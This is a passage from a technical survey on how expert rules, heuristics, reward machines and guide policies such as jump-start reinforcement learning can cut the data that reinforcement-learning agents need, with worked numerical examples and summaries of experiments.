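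A designer might find a potential by roughly estimating the optimal value function, which is the ideal choice. Ng and colleagues did this in experiments that Klassen describes. In a grid where each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and gives a reward of −1, they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. They used −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is the approximate number of steps for the whole task and n is the number of subgoals completed. With t = 40 and two flags collected, the potential is −20. The five rules for the grid task imply a similar order (key, door, box), and an expert could turn them into a potential in the same way.

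### The same effect from starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note that first appeared in 2003, proved that a suitable choice of initial values can do everything that potential-based shaping does. It compared two Q-learners, one that starts with a table of values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping rewards, and another that starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping rewards.

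Suppose Φ rises from 0.40 to 0.60 when the agent toggles the locked door. If Q₀ is zero everywhere, the shaped learner's error is 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.194, all of it from F. The other learner already has estimates of 0.40 and 0.60, so its error is also 0.194. Both make the same correction, so their tables still differ by exactly Φ and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Φ(s) raises the estimates for all actions in a state equally, so it does not affect which action has the highest estimate. Given the same experiences, the two learners choose their next action with identical probabilities under ε-greedy and most other common action-selection methods.

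The result also shows that a potential leaves out the action an expert rule names. Because Φ rates only states, the shaped agent is as likely at the start of training to drop the key in front of the door as to toggle the door. It develops a preference only after trying the actions and seeing where they lead. To make the agent favour toggling from the first step, a designer has to raise that action's initial value.

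Initial values strongly affect how fast an agent finds its goal, and by Wiewiora's result, so do potentials. He cites earlier work showing that, in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, the time to find it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low. If they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, the growth is only polynomial. An optimistic agent lowers its estimate of whatever it tries and moves on to something else, whereas a pessimistic one tends to repeat the first thing it tried.

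The negative distance to the key is a pessimistic potential for the grid task, because true values there lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still ten tiles from the key receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. Over an endless attempt, the discounted sum of these rewards is 10, which equals −Φ(s₀) and is the same total that every other policy receives. The theorem therefore holds, but early in training the agent is still rewarded for doing nothing. Müller and colleagues avoid this by requiring potentials of zero or more, so that standing still never earns a positive shaping reward.

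Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the optimal value function as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With this potential, the best action in each state has a shaped value of zero and every other action has a negative value. If all estimates start at zero, trying the best action leaves its estimate unchanged, and the agent still has to try the other actions to learn that they are worse. If the estimates start slightly below zero, the estimate for an optimal action rises above the rest as soon as the agent tries it.

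*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) reviews later work that reached a similar conclusion, that the learning speed of ε-greedy learners depends on how optimistic their initial values are compared with the potential. It also mentions provable gains for some learners that build a model of their environment, and stresses that the equivalence holds only under strict conditions. Wiewiora proved it for tables of values. In a neural network, correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, and the network needs training before its initial outputs match Φ. Wiewiora suggested that shaping may still be useful where the agent's representation of states is limited, since the potential can be any function.

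### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Potential-based shaping leaves the agent's planning horizon as long as before. If an expert already has a good estimate of each state's long-term value, the agent should not need to look far ahead, but a learner that receives only the shaped reward has no way to know this. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the estimate to shorten the horizon. They call it a heuristic, h(s), and mix it into the reward with a coefficient λ between 0 and 1:

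r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)], with the discount factor lowered to λγ

Here E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the possible next states. At λ = 1 the agent faces the original problem, while at λ = 0 it looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything beyond that.

The horizon, commonly measured as 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. With λ = 0.9, the discount factor falls to 0.891 and the horizon to 1/0.109, or about 9 steps. A reward sixty steps away, which counted 55 per cent as much as an immediate one, now counts 0.1 per cent as much, so the heuristic has to account for distant rewards. When the agent opens the door, its learning target is 0.099 × h(s′) + 0.891 × V(s′), which gives the expert's heuristic a tenth of the weight on future rewards and the agent's own estimate nine tenths.

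Cheng and colleagues split the performance gap between any policy and the best possible one into a regret term and a bias term. Regret measures how badly the policy solves the shortened problem. It tends to be smaller when λ is low, because a short-horizon problem needs less data. Bias arises because the shortened problem differs from the real one. It is zero if λ = 1 or if the heuristic h is the optimal value function, and adding a constant to h does not change it. With little data, lowering λ can reduce regret by more than it increases bias. Their algorithm raises λ as data accumulate, which gradually reduces the heuristic's influence.

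If h is within ε of the optimal values everywhere, up to a constant, the published bound on the bias is ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)², or about 119ε for the numbers above. An intermediate line of the proof gives a tighter bound of about 20ε, but that is still a weak guarantee. In the grid task, where the maximum reward is 1, an error of 0.05 in the heuristic could in principle lose the agent the entire reward.

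Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for a property that matters more than overall accuracy. They call a heuristic improvable if, in every state,

maxₐ { r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] } ≥ h(s)

At least one action must lead to an immediate reward and a next state that are together worth at least as much as the current estimate. If this holds, h never exceeds the optimal value of the shortened problem, which removes one of the two sources of bias.

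A heuristic that measures the distance to the box straight through walls fails the test. For example, it might give 0.9 to a tile directly behind the box's wall and less to all the tiles around it. The agent's best move there is to stay put, which yields 0.99 × 0.9, less than the tile's own value of 0.9. With λ = 0.9, staying on that tile forever is worth about 0.82 in the shortened problem. If the way around the wall takes 30 steps over tiles rated 0.7 or less, taking it is worth at most about 0.65, so an agent that solved the shortened problem perfectly would stay behind the wall.

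The exact value function of any policy is improvable, because following that policy achieves those values. A safer way to use expert rules may therefore be to run the rule policy, record the returns from each state and use them as h. These estimates may be low, since a learner might do better than the rules. That is acceptable here, although in classical search algorithms such as A* a heuristic should never underestimate what is achievable.

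An improvable heuristic h is useful only if it also ranks the states correctly along the best route. Cheng and colleagues tested two heuristics on a chain of ten states, using the values of a random policy and those of a short-sighted one. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose towards the best states, and the agent learned the optimal policy even with λ at 0.5. The short-sighted policy's values misled the agent at that setting. A rule policy that performs decently may likewise rank the states badly.

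Only one of their experiments used hand-written knowledge. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target, with a reward of −1 at every step until it arrived, and the heuristic was mainly −100 times the distance from the arm's tip to the target. The base learner, soft actor-critic (SAC), is a standard method for continuous movements. SAC performed poorly both on its own and with potential-based shaping. With the heuristic and λ = 0.5, it reached optimal performance much faster, even though the horizon was less than two steps. Moving closer to the target is nearly always right in this task. The knowledge needed for the grid task is harder to express as a single distance, because the agent must first walk away from the box to fetch the key.

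Cheng and colleagues learned the heuristics for four simulated walking and swimming robots from about 500,000 data points, collected with 50 policies saved during earlier training. All the learners that used these heuristics also started from behaviour cloning. They learned faster, though only slightly for one robot, and they may have settled on a worse final policy for another. Potential-based shaping did worse than the unmodified reward. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to SAC's sensitivity to the scale of rewards, which shaping changes.

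They also tried PPO on the 16 video games of the Procgen suite, and the heuristics helped in half of them and made little difference in most others. But each heuristic came from policies from an earlier PPO run of 8 million steps, as long as the run it was meant to speed up. These results show that a good heuristic is useful, but not that the procedure saves data overall. Hand-written rules could make the earlier run unnecessary, but the heuristic might be worse.

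### Reward machines

A distance is a poor summary of a task with several stages. With the door closed, an agent on a given tile should go back for the key only if it isn't already carrying it. In some tasks, the reward also depends on earlier events that are no longer visible in the current state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to visit a coffee machine and then an office. The agent observes only its position, so when it reaches the office, it can't tell from its current observation whether it has fetched the coffee.

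A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a small diagram of stages connected by arrows, where each arrow stands for an event and can carry a reward. For the coffee task, the machine starts in "no coffee", moves to "has coffee" when the agent visits the coffee machine, and then to "done" when the agent reaches the office. Another stage represents irreversible failure. The agent receives the current stage along with its observation, so standard learning algorithms work as usual. For the grid task, the stages would be "no key", "has key", "door open" and "done".

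Designers can also assign a potential Φ to each stage and set the shaping reward to F = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), where u is the stage before the step and u′ the stage after it. If dropping the key returns the machine to "no key", the agent loses what it gained by picking the key up. With a fixed bonus for each move to "has key", the agent could keep collecting the bonus by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again.

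The machine relies on a detector for each event, and real detectors make mistakes. Parac and colleagues replace the single current stage with a probability for each stage. In their worked example, the agent steps onto the coffee machine's tile and the detector outputs a probability of 0.65 for coffee. The agent then assigns about 0.65 to "has coffee" and 0.35 to "no coffee", and shaping uses the average potential weighted by these probabilities. If "has coffee" has a potential of 0.5 and "no coffee" has 0, the average is about 0.33. A false alarm therefore produces a smaller reward than it would if the agent treated the detection as certain.

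Their method, Prob-IRM, learns the machine itself from past attempts, and learns a new one whenever an attempt does not fit the current one. Agents using it performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines and better than a recurrent network, which has to build up its own memory of past observations. The method reduces the work of writing rules, but the expert still has to choose the events and provide the detectors. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) deals with noise in the rewards instead of the events. Its algorithm also learns the machine from the agent's exploration and converges to an optimal policy in the limit.

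Language models can now write the whole machine. *ARM-FM* (Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a description and an image of each task. GPT-4o produced the stages, the code that detects the events and a short instruction for each stage. Another model criticised the drafts, and a human could intervene. A value-based learner with these machines solved three difficult Minigrid tasks almost perfectly, including *Blocked Unlock Pickup*, the version with a ball in front of the door. The baselines, which included a learner with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose actions directly, made no progress. Each result is an average over only three random seeds, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

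Besides receiving the rewards, these agents' network read the instruction for the current stage. In a separate test on up to ten tasks at once, the instructions alone helped little, the rewards alone allowed some learning, and performance stayed high only with both. Castanver and colleagues add the machine's rewards to those of the environment and prove that well-designed machines preserve the optimal policy. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the language model designed the machine well.

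### Flawed plans on a limited budget

Müller and colleagues tested what happens when the steps in an expert's plan are wrong. Their potential rises as the agent completes the steps, and the agent is free to skip some. In theory, this makes errors in the plan harmless in the long run, but their agents had only 500,000 interactions.

In the simplest version, the potential grows by the same amount with every completed step. This causes trouble in long plans, because with γ below 1 the agent loses a little shaping reward for each action that does not complete a step, and the loss is proportional to the potential it has already accumulated. After a while, the penalty for searching outweighs the reward for having completed the last step. Müller and colleagues derive how many further actions this takes. They propose a potential that multiplies by a base b at each step instead, and use b = 32. For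 γ = 0.99, their formulas give these values:

| Plan step just completed | Equal increments | Multiplied by 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 68 actions | 344 actions |
| 6th | 17 actions | 344 actions |
| 11th | 8 actions | 344 actions |
| 16th | 5 actions | 344 actions |

One test was a household task with several keys, two locked doors and a charging station. The expert's plan did not specify which key fits which door. By the end of training, an unaided Q-learner could solve the task reliably in 40 per cent of runs, while both shaped learners solved it reliably. When the experimenters added ten useless steps to the start of the plan, the learner with equal increments failed every evaluation, making it worse than the unaided learner. The learner with the multiplied potential had the highest success rate of the methods tested.

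In a crafting game, the plan began with gathering four pieces of wood, although the agent could carry only one. All ten runs with the multiplied potential solved the task reliably after 150,000 interactions, while only one run with equal increments solved it, unreliably and at the very end. A competing method that trains a separate policy for each part of the plan never succeeded, because it requires a plan that can be carried out in the given order.

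The invariance theorem applies to both potentials, yet with the same amount of training, one produced near-perfect agents and the other produced failures. The theorem only guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, which doesn't help an agent that runs out of training before it gets near that policy. The multiplied potential may also have limits, because its values can become very small. In a ten-step plan with b = 32 and a final reward of 1, the first step has a potential of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The Q-learners in these experiments stored values in a table, where even tiny differences can determine which action ranks highest, but a neural network would probably not learn such small differences.

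The theorem also doesn't cover safety during training. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the key, and zero when an attempt ends, as the proof requires. An agent five tiles from the key that steps into lava receives 0 − (−5) = +5, while a step towards the key earns about +1. Over a full attempt, these rewards add up to the same total either way, but a new learner whose estimates all start at zero will at first rate the lava as the better choice. If the designer adds 10 to the potential of every state except those that end an attempt, the same step into lava earns −5. Both versions have the same optimal policy, which avoids the lava, but the agent may die far more often while learning it with the first.

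## Letting rules guide exploration: how much data they save

Expert rules can guide exploration directly, either by determining the agent's action at some steps or by making the recommended actions more likely. Reward shaping changes the agent's rewards but still leaves the agent to pick its own actions, which it does more or less at random early in training. How much data direct guidance saves depends largely on how poorly random exploration would have worked.

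### The cost of exploring at random

Suppose a task consists of 20 consecutive choices between two actions, and the agent receives a reward only at the end, if every choice was right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰). A rule policy that is right 90 per cent of the time at each step succeeds about once in eight attempts (0.9²⁰ = 0.12). At 20 steps per attempt, the random agent needs an average of about 21 million interactions to find its first reward, while the rule policy needs about 165.

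*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a task of this kind, called a combination lock, to show how badly ordinary exploration can do. It considers an ε-greedy learner whose value estimates all start at zero. The estimates stay at zero until the first reward, so all actions tie for best and the agent in effect chooses at random. With H binary choices, it needs at least 2^H attempts on average to reach that reward.

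The rules save much less data in short tasks. With three choices, the random agent succeeds in one attempt in eight, and the rule policy in nearly three in four. The rules also save less if the environment rewards each right choice immediately, because a single mistake then reveals the right option at that step. Without any rules, the agent makes about ten mistakes in all, so it opens the lock after about 11 attempts.

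The figure of one in eight also depends on the rule policy's mistakes being random, but most if-then rules make the same mistake every time. A policy that is right in 18 of the 20 choices and always wrong in the other two is also right 90 per cent of the time, but it never opens the lock. If the agent takes a random action one time in ten and otherwise follows these rules, it opens the lock about once in 1,000 attempts, or about once in 53 if the rules get only one choice wrong.

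Many benchmark tasks are easier than the lock. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, compiled complete tables of states, transitions and rewards for 155 deterministic tasks from Atari, Procgen and Minigrid. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always taking the action that would earn the most reward on average if all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

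The lock has this property too, but the right first choice raises the chance of success under random play by only about one in 500,000, a difference an agent could hardly detect. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define an "effective horizon", which combines how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively with how many random trials it needs to judge each result. This measure predicted how much data PPO needs better than earlier theory did, and also predicted the effects of shaping and of pretrained starting policies. Rules can help most where the effective horizon is long.

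### Jump-start reinforcement learning

Uchendu and colleagues' method, jump-start reinforcement learning, lets a guide policy begin each attempt and the learner finish it. The guide can take any form. Uchendu and Xiao (2022), in *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies*, mention scripted policies and even live human demonstrators, and require only that the guide does better than random exploration and can choose actions from what it observes. The procedure is as follows:

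1. Run the guide alone and measure how many steps it takes on average to solve the task.
2. Let the guide act for most of that number of steps in each attempt, then hand over to the learner.
3. Train the learner on the data and regularly test how well guide and learner do together.
4. When the average result is close enough to the best so far, make the handover earlier.
5. Repeat until the learner acts from the first step.

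In the lock, the guide would make the first 19 choices and the learner the last. A guide that is right 90 per cent of the time makes all 19 correctly in 13.5 per cent of attempts, and the learner then guesses correctly half the time, so together they succeed about once in 15 attempts. Once the learner knows the last choice, the guide makes only the first 18, and so on until the learner makes all 20. If one success is enough to learn each choice, this takes about 130 attempts on average. The learner then opens the lock every time, while the guide alone would succeed only about once in eight attempts.

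Uchendu and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified version in which the learner works on one step at a time, as in this example. After T attempts, the gap between the learned policy's expected reward and the best possible one is at most of the order

C × H^(5/2) × S^(1/2) × A / T^(1/2)

for a task with H steps, S states and A actions, provided that the learner uses an exploration algorithm called FALCON+. With ε-greedy exploration, the bound becomes C × H^(7/3) × S^(1/3) × A^(1/3) / T^(1/3). If C stays the same, doubling the length of the task multiplies the attempts needed by 32 with FALCON+ and by 128 with ε-greedy exploration. Without a guide, going from 20 choices to 40 multiplies them by a million.

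C measures how well the guide covers the route to the goal. It is the largest ratio, across all states and steps, of the best policy's probability of being in a state to the guide's probability of being there. The guide may choose wrong actions as long as it reaches the right states often enough. This requirement is weaker than the usual one in research on learning from recorded data, where the recordings must also contain the right actions.

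For the lock, C is 1/0.9¹⁹, or about 7.4. With 100 choices it would be about 34,000, because a guide that is right 90 per cent of the time rarely reaches the end of such a long sequence. The theorem treats C as fixed, so it guarantees a moderate data requirement for long tasks only if the guide reliably reaches the later stages. The bound is also too loose to predict how much data is needed. If the omitted constant is 1, the bound for the 20-choice lock is several billion attempts, far more than random exploration needs.

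If the guide never reaches a state that the best policy passes through, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. This happens in the grid task when the expert forgets the rule about dropping the key, because the guide is then never in the second room with empty hands. In practice, a jump start could still work. The guide takes the agent to the box, and the learner has to discover only four actions: turn aside, drop the key, turn back and pick up the box. With six available actions and free tiles on both sides, random exploration gets this right about once in 650 tries. In the lock, a single mistake that the guide always makes is far more harmful because the agent cannot recover from it. Uchendu and colleagues warn that a guide that stands still can make learning slower than with random exploration.

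### What the experiments measured

Uchendu and colleagues' main tests used a simulated four-legged robot in mazes and a simulated hand. The baseline, implicit Q-learning (IQL), first learns from recorded data and then continues learning in the environment. The jump-started agents were guided by a policy that IQL had learned from the same recordings. All agents then trained for a million steps, with 20 random seeds. Scores have a nominal maximum of 100. With "random handover", the number of guide steps varied randomly between attempts instead of shrinking.

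| Task | Recorded steps | IQL alone | Jump start | Random handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10,000 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 5.1 |
| Medium maze | 100,000 | 15.7 | 81.5 | 67.0 |
| Medium maze | 1,000,000 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 86.3 |
| Large maze | 100,000 | 4.1 | 34.4 | 22.4 |
| Large maze | 1,000,000 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| Opening a door by hand | 100,000 | 50.2 | 28.5 | 24.3 |

The jump start helped most with 100,000 recorded steps. With 1,000, no agent learned either maze, presumably because the guide was too poor. With a million, IQL did not need the jump start. In the door task, the jump start lowered the score considerably.

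Results were similar for a robot arm that had to grasp objects using camera images, with three seeds per method. With only 20 demonstrations, a Q-learner called QT-Opt never learned to lift an arbitrary object, while its jump-started version succeeded 91 per cent of the time. With 200 demonstrations, both reached 92 per cent. When the arm had to pick out one particular object, the jump-started version still did better with 2,000 demonstrations, succeeding 52 per cent of the time compared with 15 per cent for QT-Opt alone.

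The jump-started learners in the table began with random weights. Uchendu and colleagues also tried starting the learner with a copy of the guide's networks. In the medium maze with 100,000 recorded steps, this reduced the score from 81.5 to 15.8, about the same as IQL alone. In the large maze with a million recorded steps, it raised the score slightly. A mediocre policy may therefore be more useful as a guide than as a set of starting weights.

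*Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a guide made of hand-written rules, unlike the earlier guides described above. The study trained an agent to land a simulated 50-tonne rocket that starts about 2,000 metres up, falling at roughly 300 metres per second. The rocket has to touch down within five metres of the target along each horizontal axis, at no more than one metre per second, in wind that the agent cannot observe. The guide was an existing controller that follows reference trajectories and corrects deviations by fixed formulas. The guide landed the rocket successfully 8 per cent of the time, and the trained agent did so 97 per cent of the time.

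Jiang and colleagues had to change the handover schedule because PPO learns only from its current policy's recent experience. If the handover moves in large steps, the agent can face altitudes and speeds it has never seen, and it may forget what it has learned. A random handover avoids these jumps but gives the agent too little practice from the actual starting point. They therefore draw the number of guide steps at random between zero and an upper limit, and gradually lower the limit to zero as the success rate allows.

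The rise from 8 to 97 per cent compares a trained agent with its guide, so it does not measure how much data the guide saved. Jiang and colleagues also refined the reward, the conditions for ending an attempt and the smoothness of the controls, so some of the improvement may not have come from the jump start. Still, standard algorithms fail on this task, and a controller that usually crashed was good enough to make it learnable. In StarCraft, a starting win rate of about one in ten was likewise enough for ProLoNets to learn from.

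### Pulling the learner towards a rule-based driver

A jump start gives the guide full control for part of each attempt. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) contrasts this with methods that mix an expert's actions into the learner's throughout training, and with methods that penalize the learner during training for deviating from the expert. It recommends using the guide mainly at the start and removing it once the learner improves reliably.

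*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests a penalty for deviating from a rule-based driver. On a simulated highway, two slow vehicles block the agent's way. To pass them, the agent has to brake, let the vehicle beside it pull ahead, and change lanes behind it. Braking lowers the reward at first, so an ordinary SAC agent learned to keep following the slow traffic. The rule-based driver can perform the manoeuvre but drives cautiously.

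The cost is a KL penalty, which grows as the learner's action probabilities π depart from those of the rules:

D = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / π_rule(a)]

The driver has nine actions, which combine three accelerations with three steering angles, and the rules always pick one. In π_rule, Zhang and colleagues give that action a probability of 0.9 and each of the other eight 0.0125, because a probability of 1 would make the penalty infinite whenever the learner gave any other action some probability. The penalty is 0.11 for a learner that always picks the rules' action, 1.71 for one that spreads its choices evenly, and 4.38 for one that always picks a particular other action. The weight on the penalty is 200 times SAC's entropy coefficient, which controls how much the agent is encouraged to vary its actions. This weight starts at 2, so the weighted penalty for always picking a particular other action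 is about 8.8 per step at first, while the driving reward never exceeds about 1.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded 200 episodes of the rule-based driver and mixed them into the learner's training data. The recordings' share of that data fell from 60 per cent to zero over the first 1,000 training episodes, and each recorded action earned a bonus of 2.

| Agent | Escaped | Total reward | Collisions |
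|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver | 100% | 24.7 | 0% |
| SAC | 0% | 21.3 | 0% |
| SAC with KL penalty | 0% | 26.8 | 0% |
| SAC with recordings | 100% | 36.7 | 5% |
| SAC with both | 100% | 44.9 | 0% |

The agent escaped only with the recordings. With the KL penalty alone, it learned more slowly than plain SAC and never overtook. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty restricted exploration, but an agent that stays close to a driver who always escapes ought to escape too. The penalty may have faded before the agent had learned the whole manoeuvre, since its weight falls with the entropy coefficient. The penalty does seem to have helped when combined with the recordings, and the agent then avoided collisions.

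The baseline in this experiment was weak. The discount factor was 0.8 and the simulation ran at two steps per second, so a reward ten seconds away counted only about 1 per cent as much as an immediate one. An agent trained this way gains little from braking now to drive faster later. Two other baselines learned from recordings in which the driver escaped every time, but they never escaped either. The paper does not state how many training runs the figures cover.

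### Biasing choices with logical rules

*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) builds logical rules into the way DQN chooses actions. DQN is a Q-learner that stores its value estimates in a neural network. Under one of the rules for *Door Key*, the agent should pick up a key if its hands are empty and the key is the same colour as the door.

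The rules affect both kinds of ε-greedy choice. When the agent explores, each recommended action gets a weight ρ and every other action gets 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8, the value used in the experiments, and one recommended action out of five, the agent takes that action half the time instead of a fifth of the time. When the agent exploits what it has learned, it first multiplies each action's estimated value by 1 + ε × weight. Suppose the network estimates 0.40 for the recommended action and 0.50 for another. With ε = 1, these become 0.72 and 0.60, so the agent takes the recommended action. By the time ε has fallen to 0.3, they become 0.50 and 0.53, so it takes the other one. When the estimated values are negative, the multiplication makes the recommended action look worse instead of better. The tasks in the paper have no negative rewards, but other tasks do.

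Veronese and colleagues compared their rule-guided agent with plain DQN and with DQN with a reward machine, over five seeds. On an eight-by-eight grid with one key, all three did about equally well. With two or four keys of different colours, the rule-guided agent earned more than twice DQN's return. It also did best on a 16-by-16 grid with one or two keys, but no method learned the version with four. Checking the rules added at most about 5 per cent to the running time. Most of the gain came from rescaling the values. Biased exploration alone gave a smaller improvement but a faster start.

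A value of ρ close to 1 hurt performance because the rules were imperfect. Values of 0.5 or less also did poorly, because at 0.5 the rules have no effect on exploration, and below that they steer the agent away from the recommended actions.

Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, adapted the idea to PPO in two ways. One, the "product" method, multiplies the probability of each recommended action by up to 2, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At the full factor of 2, a recommended action's probability rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Over ten decisive steps, this gain compounds. If the rules recommend the right action each time, and each starts at 20 per cent, the chance of getting all ten right rises by a factor of about 165.

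The other method, "SymLoss", adds a term to the training objective instead of altering the agent's choices directly. The term pushes the policy towards the rules' probabilities, weighting each action by its advantage, which is PPO's estimate of how much better than expected the action turned out. Before the first reward, these estimates contain no information about the task, so the term cannot direct the agent to the goal.

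The results fit this difference. Only the product method came close to optimal performance on the 16-by-16 grid with four keys. In a task where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order, SymLoss fell below plain PPO once the task required a second sequence of colours. But in an office task where the agent fetches coffee and mail, SymLoss started slowly and finished with the highest return, while the product method levelled off earlier. Murari and colleagues report these results as learning curves. The training budgets were large, up to 100 million steps for the hardest grid, so the product method made some tasks learnable but still needed a lot of data.

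### Advice on request

The Verona rules are complete before training begins. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, RAEL, that instead requests a few rules from a person during training. RAEL represents each state by objects and relations, such as "left of the ladder". After each round of training, it finds the state in which the agent's choice of action is most uncertain and prompts the expert for advice. The expert names one or more actions and can add the facts that justify them. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the advice might be to move up whenever oxygen is low, whatever else is on the screen.

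The expert answered only three questions in *Kangaroo* and five in *Seaquest*. After 300,000 training steps, RAEL scored 55 in *Kangaroo* and 110 in *Seaquest*. Without the facts justifying the expert's advice, it scored 51 and 40, so explaining the advice made a large difference in *Seaquest*, where a rule about oxygen applies in many situations. Three competing methods scored zero in both games, except that one scored 20 in *Seaquest*.

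These games were simplified, with most of the threats removed, and Golivand and colleagues note that the neural baselines usually need millions of steps. The results show that RAEL learns something early, but not how many steps the other methods would need to match it. For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained agents on these games for up to 40 million steps per stage.

Advice given in advance was less successful. Golivand and colleagues advised an agent in *Kangaroo* to go up whenever it was on a ladder, by raising the estimated value of that action. The agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again, much like the simulated bicycle that rode in circles. Without this advice, it had learned to play the simplified game almost perfectly.

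### Imagined users as a substitute for rules

In some fields, experts cannot write detailed enough rules. For instance, an app that helps people stop smoking has to choose between messages and exercises, but theories of behaviour rarely predict how a particular person will react to each. Every interaction also takes a real person's time, so learning from even slightly fewer interactions would be valuable.

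In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could provide a warm start. For four earlier studies, three on smoking and one on mental well-being, they asked five open-weight models to imagine a user in a given state receiving a given intervention, and to predict the user's effort and next state. They generated 500 such samples per action, computed a policy from them and tested it in simulations based on the real participants' data.

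The resulting policies all beat the weakest baselines, which were random choice or the worst possible policy, depending on the study. Only one model, in one study, matched the policy computed from real data. In the well-being study, only one model beat a policy that ignored users' predicted reactions. Human raters who made the same predictions did about as well as the best models.

Albers and colleagues also compared the predicted reactions with the real ones. Between 40 and 200 real samples per action gave more accurate estimates than any number of generated samples, and generating more than about 200 per action hardly helped. In Shavlik's terms, this prior knowledge was "worth" at most 200 real examples per action, so it is useful before a launch, but real data soon gives better estimates afterwards. Newer models may do better than those tested, which all date from 2024, but Albers and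 colleagues expect only small gains because people's predictions were no more accurate than the models'.

### What the savings leave out

Learning curves usually omit the work that went into the guidance. Veronese and colleagues assume that designers supply the facts the rules refer to, such as whether two objects have the same colour, and a program that recognises them. Golivand and colleagues' expert answered at most five questions, but somebody first had to decide that "oxygen is low" was a fact worth tracking. The Verona rules themselves came from training on smaller versions of the tasks, and the curves for the larger versions leave out that earlier experience. (Coding agents that write programs and test them in the environment raise the same question about what to count.)

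The schedule for withdrawing the guidance also needs tuning. Uchendu and colleagues reduced the number of handover stages until the learner got stuck, then used the smallest number that still worked. In the large maze, they also varied the rule for moving to the next stage, and the final score ranged from 47 to 80. Some of this spread is probably chance, because they ran one seed per setting. Jiang and colleagues suggest that designers who set the schedule by hand should first do an extra training run with the upper limit held constant and read the schedule off the resulting curve.

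The guide's steps also count as interactions with the environment, but Jiang and colleagues' algorithm stores only the learner's part of each attempt. If the guide acts for 250 of 300 steps, the attempt uses 300 interactions and yields 50 steps of training data. This hardly matters in a fast simulator, but on a real robot the guide's steps take as long as the learner's.

The size of the saving also depends on how well the baseline explores. The lock takes a million attempts if the agent explores blindly. The R-MAX algorithm keeps a table of states and seeks out actions it has not yet tried. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, it needs at most about S × A × T steps in a deterministic task, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps per attempt. For a lock with 40 states, two actions and 20 steps per attempt, that limit is 1,600 steps, or 80 attempts,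 without any rules. A rule policy that first succeeds after eight attempts is then about ten times faster than R-MAX, but more than 100,000 times faster than blind exploration.

Uchendu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods explore efficiently, but point out that the methods must estimate their uncertainty, which is hard with neural networks and camera images. Random exploration may therefore be a fair baseline for a robot arm that learns from a camera. It is easier to beat in small grid worlds, although adding a curiosity bonus to the baseline did not help in the difficult Minigrid tasks that Castanyer and colleagues used in *ARM-FM*.

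## Why performance falls when learning takes over

An agent that starts from good rules often gets worse before it gets better. Its performance falls during the transition, the period when control passes from the expert rules to a policy changed by learning. In some experiments, agents lost nearly all of their initial success rate in this early drop, which is measured from the starting rate to the lowest rate that follows.

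Several problems can cause the same dip in a learning curve. The critic may still be untrained, or it may overestimate the value of actions that the rules never took. Random exploration can lower performance even when the underlying policy is intact, and training on early situations can make the agent forget how to handle later ones. The right remedy depends on the cause. A better critic, for example, does little for an agent that has forgotten how to handle later situations.

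### Untrained critics and inflated values

Expert rules specify actions but contain no estimates of future reward, so a designer who clones them into an actor must still start the critic from random weights. Suppose the cloned actor correctly toggles the locked door, but the random critic's estimates are 0.90 for the state before and 0.20 for the state after. The temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.99 × 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70, so the update makes toggling less likely even though the rule was right.

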